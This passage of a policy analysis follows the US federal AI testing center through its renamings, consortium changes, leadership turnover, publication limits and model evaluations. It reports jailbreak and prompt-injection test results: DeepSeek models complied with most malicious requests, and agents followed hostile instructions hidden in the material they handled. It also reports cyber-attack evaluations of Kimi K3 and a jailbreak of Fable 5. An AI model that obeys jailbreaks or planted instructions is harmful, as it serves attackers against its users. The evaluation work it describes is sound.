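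By March 2026 the center was describing its work very differently from how AISI had. Slides from NIST (2026) list the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, with five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the fourth plainly covers testing an American model for dangers before its release. Less than six weeks later, the center announced agreements to do more of this testing, though the slides might have suggested it was ending.

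### New terms for the consortium

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name for almost a year after the institute's name changed. NIST renamed and reorganized the consortium in a Federal Register notice of May 29, 2026. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), NIST said the consortium would now "focus on AI innovation and adoption" and that the change would help carry out the AI Action Plan.

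Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes (American National Standards Institute [ANSI], 2026). An organization that had joined to work on safety could therefore either accept the new purpose or leave. NIST also requires members to name everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally, according to its Q&A page.

The consortium's six task groups are closer to the old purpose than the announcement suggests. They include groups on evaluation methods, chemical and biological security, and the "bias effects" of generative AI, none of which is mainly about adoption. If the groups do what their titles describe, the consortium may do more work on risk than its official purpose implies.

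It is hard to know whether the reorganization interrupted anything, because FedScoop noted that the consortium's work had been unclear since it was set up. The consortium grew from about 200 members at the start to about 280 when NIST renamed it, but most or all of that growth happened under Biden. The U.S. Department of Commerce had already reported about 280 members in its review of the year after the 2023 order.

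### "Super intelligence"

The center's second renaming began in July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he could not stand the name "artificial" intelligence. He tried "supreme intelligence" in December, polled his followers on several alternatives on September 19, 2026, and settled on "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations three days later, according to Hendrix's timeline. On September 29 he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order directs the executive branch to use "super intelligence" and "SI", and to "not acknowledge" the older terms, as far as the law permits.

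By September 30, NIST's general page on AI had become *Super intelligence* (2017), though the menu still listed the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organizations that use AI, under its old name. The center became CAISSI. Its mission page repeats, almost word for word, the six tasks that Lutnick announced in June 2025. The main changes are that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The careers page, updated the day after the order, says that the seventeen taskings "remain relevant".

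An executive order cannot change the words of a statute. The law that organizes much of the government's AI research is still the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to the legal database CounselStack, and agencies will have to keep using its terms where they apply it.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything, but in federal documents the term now also covers ordinary chatbots. Readers can no longer tell from the title of federal guidance on super intelligence whether it concerns today's products or machines that do not exist yet. This makes it harder to search the records or draft a law, but it does not change what the center's staff do each day.

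### What the center did afterwards

On September 30, 2025, four months after the first renaming, the center published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

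The security results were more striking. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow hostile instructions hidden in material they were handling for a user. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

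These measurements are useful, and Lutnick used them to argue for a policy, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." A high jailbreak rate is a good reason not to build a bank's customer service on a particular model, but it does not show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. Some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders could not repeat the whole comparison.

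Later evaluations gave the Chinese models more credit. In spring 2026 the center judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July it found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other open-weight Chinese models (NIST (2026)). Staff required to produce only bad news about China would probably have left out the GLM-5.2 finding.

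The center also kept working with its British counterpart. In July 2026 the two institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in, and noted that the simulated network had no active defenders. This careful technical work would also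 have fitted the center's earlier mandate as AISI.

### The testing agreements and the forty evaluations

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before release. AISI had signed the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Its director said at the time that they were meant to advance "the science of AI safety", and AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies (NIST).

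The center kept its older agreements but renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements now support voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The listed aims do not include "safety". The testing looks at least as thorough as before. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

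Axios observed that the center had continued testing, although people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration. It also reported that the administration had moved toward more oversight that spring. The expansion may therefore have resulted more from the newest models' capabilities than from the center's mandate.

The same announcement says that the center had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes only about half a dozen evaluations of named models under all three of the center's names, and some of those came after the announcement. Most of the forty must therefore have gone only to developers and officials, though some accounts wrongly treat the figure as the number of published evaluations.

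The figure is also of little use for comparing the center before and after it was renamed. NIST did not give a starting date, so the forty may include tests that AISI ran in 2024. It did not define "evaluation" either, so a two-day check of one skill and a two-month study of a whole model might each count as one.

The center's publications about models have changed more clearly. AISI published the results of tests it ran with the British institute on American models that were about to be released. Since June 2025, every evaluation of a named model on NIST's list has been of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. The AI Action Plan called for this focus on Chinese models. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments, but the center published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the order either had exceptions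 or did not last. The center now publishes a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models but very little about those of American models, which far more Americans use.

The center has also kept writing guidance. In early 2026 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST draft on how to run automated tests of language models. Under the CAISSI name it has issued practices for handling incidents during "super intelligence training and evaluation" and a draft on measuring how much a system improves what people can do, with comments due by February 22, 2027. Both subjects were on the center's list of work before the president changed the terminology. Cihon, who worked at CAISI, was presenting on incident response in May.

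### Britain's change of name

Britain renamed its institute first. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's task, and Washington made a similar change four months later. Both governments dropped the word "safety", moved toward national security, and gave up work on social harms that critics associated with policing speech.

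The British institute nevertheless kept growing, and by mid-2026 it was far larger than CAISI. It also kept a broad view of what security includes. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which is close to the original meaning of AI safety.

Dropping the word "safety" from a body's name is, by itself, weak evidence of decline. Britain's government renamed an institute it wanted to expand, while the American administration renamed one whose founding order it had revoked and whose budget Congress held flat. Coding both events as "safety institute weakened" would be wrong about Britain and only partly right about the United States.

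### How to tell a cosmetic change from a real one

The better method is to compare the body's tasks, budget, staff and outputs before and after the change. If all four stay about the same, the change is cosmetic. If the tasks change and the outputs change with them, the change is real, even if the budget and headcount stay the same. If the budget or staff falls while the tasks stay the same, the body is being weakened, and the new name may be a distraction.

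| | AISI to CAISI, June 2025 | CAISI to CAISSI, autumn 2026 | British institute, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Content authentication dropped, work on rivals' AI added | Same, with new vocabulary | Bias and free speech dropped |
| Budget | Flat | Too early to tell | Grew |
| Staff | Departures, but no published count | Too early to tell | Grew |
| Outputs | Testing continued, published evaluations turned to Chinese models | Guidance continued | Testing continued and expanded |
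| Judgment | Real but partial | Cosmetic so far | Real narrowing, with more capacity |

The tasks should come from the operative list in a mandate, not from the speeches around it. Lutnick's remarks in June 2025 suggested a much bigger break than CAISI's six listed tasks did. Sorting outputs by subject and audience also helps, because a simple count of CAISI's evaluations would have shown that the office was busy but not that it had turned away from publishing on American models.

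An evaluation published a month after a renaming probably began before it, so a fair comparison needs about a year of evaluations from each side of the change. The change to CAISSI is only about two months old. None of the center's six teams was hiring on September 30, 2026, according to its careers page, but the budget, the end of the fiscal year or a wider freeze could explain that. The new name would be a more likely cause if hiring had stopped at CAISSI but continued at similar offices in NIST.

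## Appointing and removing the people in charge

The head of a testing office decides which models to test first, whom to hire and how bluntly to report bad results. A government that controls this post can change the office's work without changing its budget or written mandate. It can choose leaders for their loyalty, veto a candidate because of past associations, leave the post empty, appoint only an acting head, or dismiss the whole board if one runs the office.

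Appointing a loyal leader increases political control of an oversight body almost at once. The effect on the body's capacity depends on the leader's expertise. A loyal director who understands model testing may win money and attention that a neutral expert could not get. One who doesn't understand it cannot tell a weak evaluation from a strong one, and the staff soon learn which results are unwelcome.

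Vetoing candidates over their past associations shrinks the pool mostly by deterring other people from applying. Suppose 100 people in the country could run the testing center and 20 of them have worked at a company the president dislikes. If the White House rejects one of the 20 for that reason, the other 19 will probably not apply. If half of the remaining 80 also stay away because they think their own employer could be next, the pool falls to 40 after a single rejection.

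An acting head can keep routine work going but has less reason to start a two-year project. A company negotiating over access to its unreleased models also cannot know whether the next director will honor the agreement. An acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will choose the permanent head. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally limits acting service to 210 days, with extensions in some cases, but it covers only posts that need Senate confirmation. The director of the testing center does not need Senate confirmation, so the center could have an acting head indefinitely.

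Dismissing a whole board removes the knowledge its members built up by working together. It can also leave the board without a quorum, and restoring one may require several new members, with a Senate vote on each.

### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center, then called CAISI. Burns was out within days, and there are two accounts of why.

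According to a summary by MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave Commerce's version. It cited unnamed sources who said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal later corrected the article, which had originally said Burns would leave CAISI.

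The accounts differ on whether Burns had actually started the job and on whether the White House or Commerce made the decision. Both could be partly right, since a new director may start work before the paperwork is finished, and a department may announce a decision that the White House made. They don't conflict on the reason, because Commerce didn't give one.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The National Security Agency (NSA) was still using Anthropic's Mythos model the month Burns lost the job, according to an Axios report that Mitchell noted.

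The White House seems to have been worried about a former Anthropic employee running the center, not about industry experience in general. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, was still the center's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. Until 2024, he had also been a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, according to Anthropic. The comparison isn't exact, because Christiano was a holdover in a less visible job.

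Fall was a more conventional choice. MeriTalk reported that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He resigned on July 20, about three months after taking over. Commerce confirmed the resignation but gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026).

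Accounts of the center's standing at that moment conflict. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, wrote that the White House had elevated the center's work as a key way to judge which models were a real jump in capability. Transformer had described the center earlier that month as sidelined. Fall left about a month after the administration reportedly stopped the center from publishing its assessments. He has not published his reasons and nobody else has documented them, so these facts don't establish that he left out of protest or frustration.

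A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. That may be true, but the department's April statement called him "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had been sworn in as NIST director only on June 30. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* noted that he now had two demanding jobs. NIST also had unfilled posts of its own. Before Raman, it had been without a confirmed director since the previous one stepped down in January 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. NIST slides from June 2025 listed acting officials as chief financial officer, chief counsel and head of the office that coordinates standards.

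The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director of the center within weeks, but there was still none on November 8, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center has kept issuing guidance, but technical staff can finish a draft without much help from a director. A vacancy is more likely to affect work that needs a leader's authority, such as signing a new testing agreement, recruiting a senior scientist or telling the White House something it doesn't want to hear. An acting director who also has to run all of NIST is not well placed to resist pressure such as the request for staff to report informally to a White House office.

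### The dismissals of early 2025

The administration had already removed leaders or members of several technology and security bodies. Its broadest action was at the Department of Homeland Security, where acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all advisory committee memberships on January 20, 2025. In a memo, Huffman gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason and invited the former members to reapply.

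One of these committees was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reports that the board lost its outside members. It was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated telecommunications companies and targeted the communications of people tied to Trump and Vice President Vance. Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired from CISA in 2020, had also been a member but left two days before the memo.

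A dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle on a way of investigating (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected new members to start almost from scratch, because interview notes don't convey everything people learned in the room.

The memo also removed every member of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised the department on AI in critical infrastructure. The government probably lost less from these removals, because some of the members could usually reach a president without a seat on the board. When the department announced the board in April 2024, its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

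Republicans defended the dismissals as a normal change of team. Representative Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, told Nextgov that the previous CISA director had chosen the review board's members and that the new leadership should be able to decide the board's future. Brian Harrell, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, also said such changes were common and that reducing risks quickly "requires ideological synergies". But *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by a former adviser to the department, said the mass dismissal flatly contradicted how such committees had worked.

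Senator Gary Peters (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, made a narrower objection in a letter to the new secretary. He accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but complained that no qualified replacements were ready. He also noted that the review board's charter calls for respected experts, chosen without regard to party.

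Peters attached a list of the department's committees, which included panels on towing safety, boating and the piloting of ships on the Great Lakes. An order covering all of these was probably not aimed at anyone's views on Salt Typhoon. Clearing the committees was careless, given the investigation in progress, but it is weaker evidence of a purge than it first appears. A notice the department issued in March 2025 also casts some doubt on the idea that it simply wanted new members. The notice terminated discretionary advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

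Party mattered at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. The White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign and kept its one Republican, Beth Williams. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten received emails on January 21 giving them two days to resign, and the White House fired them when they refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Felten is a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical knowledge that few of its members have. With only Williams left, the board had no quorum and could not start new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*.

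LeBlanc and Felten sued and won in May 2025. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that unlimited removal power would make the members "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's ruling while it considered the government's appeal. Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) report in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one about the FTC. So the president got most of the practical benefit of the dismissals well before the courts settled whether they were legal.

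On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration fired General Timothy Haugh, the director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. It also removed his civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, and planned to reassign her. The Pentagon gave no reason, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*. Nakashima, Strobel and Schaffer (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the far-right activist Laura Loomer confirmed she had pressed Trump for the firings at a meeting the day before. Nextgov's *Trump fires head of NSA and Cyber Command* (2025) described the move as an apparent effort to remove an official the White House considered insufficiently loyal.

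The NSA does not need a quorum to operate, and the Brennan Center noted that it largely escaped steep budget cuts. Any harm is therefore more likely to affect its independence than its capacity. This matters for AI because the NSA shares responsibility for the classified testing of frontier models. An NSA director who remembers Haugh's firing might hesitate to report a result that embarrasses the president, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that hesitation.

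### Responsiveness and competence

Terry Moe's essay *The Politicized Presidency* (1985) explains why presidents of both parties want more control over appointments. Voters hold a president responsible for nearly everything the government does, but most government employees were there before the president arrived and will stay after the president leaves. Neutral experts serve whatever policy the agency has, while a president wants competent people who will also advance the president's agenda, which Moe called "responsive competence". Presidents therefore put their own people at the top of agencies and move decisions into the White House. Moe considered this a rational response to the job rather than a product of any one president's character.

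Moe used "politicization" to mean installing political appointees in an agency's leadership. This differs from replacing professional criteria with political ones, since an appointee can be an excellent scientist. Most research on the subject measures politicization in Moe's sense, by counting appointees, because researchers cannot observe why presidents chose them.

David Lewis agreed with Moe about the motive and set out to measure the harm to performance. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used grades that President George W. Bush's budget office had given to hundreds of federal programs, on a scale from 0 to 100, for their design, planning, management and results. Programs in bureaus run by political appointees got systematically lower grades than programs in bureaus run by career officials. On average the appointees had more education and more management experience outside government,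 but neither was related to the grades. The career managers had spent longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in their posts, and both were associated with higher grades.

The grades came from the White House of the president who had chosen the appointees, so any favoritism would probably have raised the appointees' scores. A more serious concern is that presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble. Lewis adjusted for differences between programs, but statistical adjustment cannot fully rule this out. Nick Gallo and Lewis (2012) later compared appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party with other appointees, and found that programs run by the first group did worse. This is closer to a test of loyalty, and it suggests that a program's performance depends on why its appointee was chosen, as well as on whether an appointee runs it.

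The testing center's directors have had little of the agency experience or time in the job that Lewis linked to good performance. Burns lasted days, Fall lasted three months, and Raman was new to NIST. A center founded in late 2023 could hardly have found a director with ten years of experience there, but it could have kept one for more than three months.

Mark Richardson's *Politicization and Expertise* (2019) used a survey of federal executives to study the career staff below the appointees. The theory behind this kind of work is that people spend years learning a difficult subject partly because they expect their knowledge to influence decisions. If they expect appointees to ignore it, some leave and others stop making the effort. Richardson's results linked politicization to both exit and weaker investment in expertise, but a survey can't fully separate cause from effect, because somebody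 who is already unhappy may see politics in every decision. Still, the mechanism fits a testing office well. Learning to test whether a model helps with biological weapons may take an evaluator months, and there is less reason to do it if nobody will read the result.

In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) asked whether tighter presidential control can make up for weak staff. Bednar combined a survey of federal executives who work on regulations with over 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. Bednar used the personnel records to measure each agency's capacity, meaning its expertise, experience and ability to work as a team. The survey showed that presidents and their representatives already have a great deal of control over which rules agencies write. But agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules,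 even after Bednar accounted for presidential control and how much the president cared about the subject. In those agencies, the usual signs of presidential control made little difference.

Bednar concludes that control and capacity are complements, so that more of one cannot replace the other. A simplified way to picture this is to multiply them:

**results for the president = control × capacity**

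Suppose control and capacity each run from 0 to 1, and an agency delivers the product of the two. An agency with control of 0.6 and capacity of 0.8 delivers 0.48. Raising control to 0.9 would increase that to 0.72 if capacity stayed the same. But if the dismissals that increased control also drove out enough experts to reduce capacity to 0.5, the agency would deliver only 0.45, slightly less than before the dismissals. These numbers are invented, but Bednar warns of this trade-off, since an agency under tighter presidential control may find it harder to hire experienced people.

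The finding applies only partly to AI testing. Finishing a regulation takes years of legal and analytical work, whereas testing one model may take days. Bednar also measures whether a rule was finished, not how good it was. But the basic point should hold for any technical body, since loyalty does not help anyone measure what a model can do.

### When the experts are the problem

There is also good evidence against presidents leaving experts alone. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched federal personnel records with voter registrations and followed procurement officers through changes of president. When the president belonged to the other party, the contracts that the same officers oversaw had larger cost overruns and longer delays. The researchers attribute this to lower morale, not deliberate obstruction. Under either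 explanation, a president has some reason to suspect that unsympathetic staff will do worse work.

A purely career-run office isn't always best either. George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas (2006) studied the revenue forecasts of American state governments, which are a good test of competence because they can later be checked against actual revenue. Agencies that chose their leaders by political appointment and their staff by merit, or the reverse, made more accurate forecasts than agencies that used one method for both. A politically appointed director above testers hired for their skill might therefore be a sensible design for an AI testing center. The president would have a say in what the center studies, but the testers would still do the measuring.

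Conflicts of interest are unusually sharp in AI because most of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. They may own shares whose value depends on a test result, or hope to return to a former employer. A director from one company would also see its competitors' unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the center weeks after Burns left, and their lawyers might well have asked about a director who had recently worked for Anthropic.

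Federal law deals with these conflicts mainly by restricting what an official works on. A criminal statute bars officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their financial interests. Ethics rules generally expect them to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. These limits are manageable for a junior evaluator but would have been awkward for Burns, because a director who had to step aside from Anthropic matters might have missed the government's testing of Mythos, one of the most important models of the year. This is probably the best argument for choosing somebody else, and Commerce could have made it publicly without insulting anyone.

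However, a ban on people from AI companies would be too blunt, because the government would avoid their conflicts of interest but lose most of the people who know how to do the tests. It would also need to consider the conflicts of everyone else with influence over AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, worked on AI policy in the White House under written ethics waivers that let him keep some investments. According to the Brennan Center, which cited media reports, he was instrumental in delaying the executive order on frontier models even after he stepped down in March 2026.

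### What would distinguish a conflict check from a loyalty test

Reviewers can check an official for conflicts of interest, meaning whether the official could gain personally from a decision, or for loyalty, meaning whose side the official is on. Both checks can lead to the same rejection, so it is hard to tell from the outcome alone which one was used, but they should leave different records.

| Evidence | Points to a conflict check | Points to a loyalty test | What is public about Burns |
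|---|---|---|---|
| What officials asked about | Shares, deferred pay, plans to return | Votes, donations, opinions, associates | Only that he had worked at Anthropic |
| When they objected | During vetting, before selection | After a political complaint | After selection, in both accounts |
| What remedies they considered | Selling shares, stepping aside from some cases | None | No reported attempt at either |
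| Who else the rule covered | Everyone with similar ties | People from one disfavored group | Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, stayed |
| Who got the job | Somebody qualified with fewer ties | Somebody qualified mainly by allegiance | Fall, a qualified science manager and former Trump official |

Most of this evidence suggests a veto over Burns's association with Anthropic. His work there was publicly known, so ordinary vetting should have raised the issue before Commerce selected him. Fall's scientific experience points the other way, since a White House that cared only about allegiance could have found someone with much less of it. The White House may also have objected to Anthropic for political reasons while Commerce was genuinely worried about conflicts of interest.

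The most useful missing evidence is Burns's ethics file. The decision was reasonable, whoever made it, if he held valuable Anthropic shares and would not sell them, but the conflict-of-interest explanation would be very hard to defend if ethics lawyers had already cleared him. For the Cyber Safety Review Board, appointing a new team of respected experts from both parties would support the claim that the 2025 changes were ordinary turnover.

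Asking candidates political questions unrelated to the job would be more direct evidence of a loyalty test. Axios reported in January 2025 that the administration was wary of candidates for cybersecurity jobs who had voted Democratic, and of conservatives who had once opposed Trump. Moussouris expected the administration to rely on people who had never commented publicly on politics or donated through ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising site. Donating to a politician gives the donor no financial stake in a test result, so conflict-of-interest rules would not need to cover it.

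The choice of the center's next permanent director should also help. If Commerce appoints somebody from OpenAI, Google or xAI who has sold their shares and agreed in writing to stay out of their former employer's cases, the same arrangement was presumably available for Burns.

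## Controlling what is published and who decides

A testing office matters only if somebody uses its results. Software buyers, researchers and legislators can act on results it publishes, but for results it keeps private, it depends on the few officials who see them and have the power to act. A government can block either route without changing the office's staff, budget or mission statement. The Trump administration seems to have partly blocked both for the testing center during 2026, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

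### A missing web page and a new order

On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On May 11, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to the center's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters checked the site itself, so the removal is certain, but Transformer noted that Commerce did not explain it. Testing continued, and the text of the NIST announcement survives in stored copies. Someone could have removed the page by accident while tidying the website. Security is a poor explanation, because knowing that three companies had signed agreements would not help an attacker.

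Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, giving the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director has the final say on it. A developer can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval before release.

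The order never mentions the center, which takes part only if NIST's director or someone else brings it in. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center already did, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

The secrecy in the order is fairly narrow. The order classifies the cyber benchmarking, but not the voluntary framework or tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. It also lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order did not take away a right the public had before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

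The same analysis, written for members of Congress, found that the order did not define a covered frontier model, provided no new money and left it unclear which organizations should do the technical work. The order also created a new risk, because a government that collects sensitive details about many companies' models in one place gives foreign hackers a better target.

### The instruction to stop publishing

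On June 9 the Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo relayed that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and that the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the report.

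Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd did not dispute the need for secrecy in some cases, praised the NSA's expertise, and agreed that the government should secure critical infrastructure. He argued that published findings help other researchers and benchmark developers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

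Budd's letter shows that the concern was not confined to the president's opponents. But it doesn't independently confirm the instruction, because its only source for that claim is the Journal's article.

The center continued to publish some work. NIST's list of its output includes the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The newest item, from November 24, is the draft on measuring uplift (how much a system improves what people can do), *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it wrote in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

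The list is consistent with a ban that exempts Chinese models. But the center's published evaluations had already turned to Chinese models a year earlier, so its public output looks much the same before and after June 9. The instruction may have blocked reports that the center was about to publish, or it may have made an existing practice a rule. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know which reports the center had ready.

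### The center's part in the Mythos and Fable decision

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on the day the Journal's article appeared. Three days later the government restricted it because of a jailbreak that raised cybersecurity concerns, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins reported on PBS that Anthropic had to disable the model, which they said was unprecedented. The government lifted the restriction on June 30.

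Governments keep testing centers to inform decisions like this one. The center had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer saw little influence from the evaluations and attributed the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently had less influence, although his department formally made the decision.

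Transformer's conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgment about what influenced a group of people in private, and the center's results may have persuaded one of them. The center was also visibly involved afterward. On the Monday after the first White House discussions, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Anthropic had to deal with the jailbreak before the government would let the model back, and somebody had to judge whether it had succeeded. The center may therefore have mattered more to lifting the restriction than to imposing it.

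The center's place in the organization chart did not help it much. It belonged to the department that signed the restriction, and its director had been briefed, but no rule required officials to consider its results before acting, or at least to explain why they disagreed with them.

### A testing framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished the order's voluntary framework in August and discussed it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to release the text. Only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The order had classified only the benchmarking, so withholding the framework was a separate choice.

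Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed at the White House told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The center still reports publicly on open models, but not on the models the framework covers.

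Secrecy also affects competition. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models. A small developer outside that group cannot tell whether its next model would be covered or how to prepare for the tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that, according to critics, Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

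The Next Web went further and called the combination of classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto gate that companies cannot challenge in public. Formally it is not a gate, because developers may decline to take part. But they may not feel free to refuse after the government forced Anthropic to disable a model in June and then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

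### Closer to the White House

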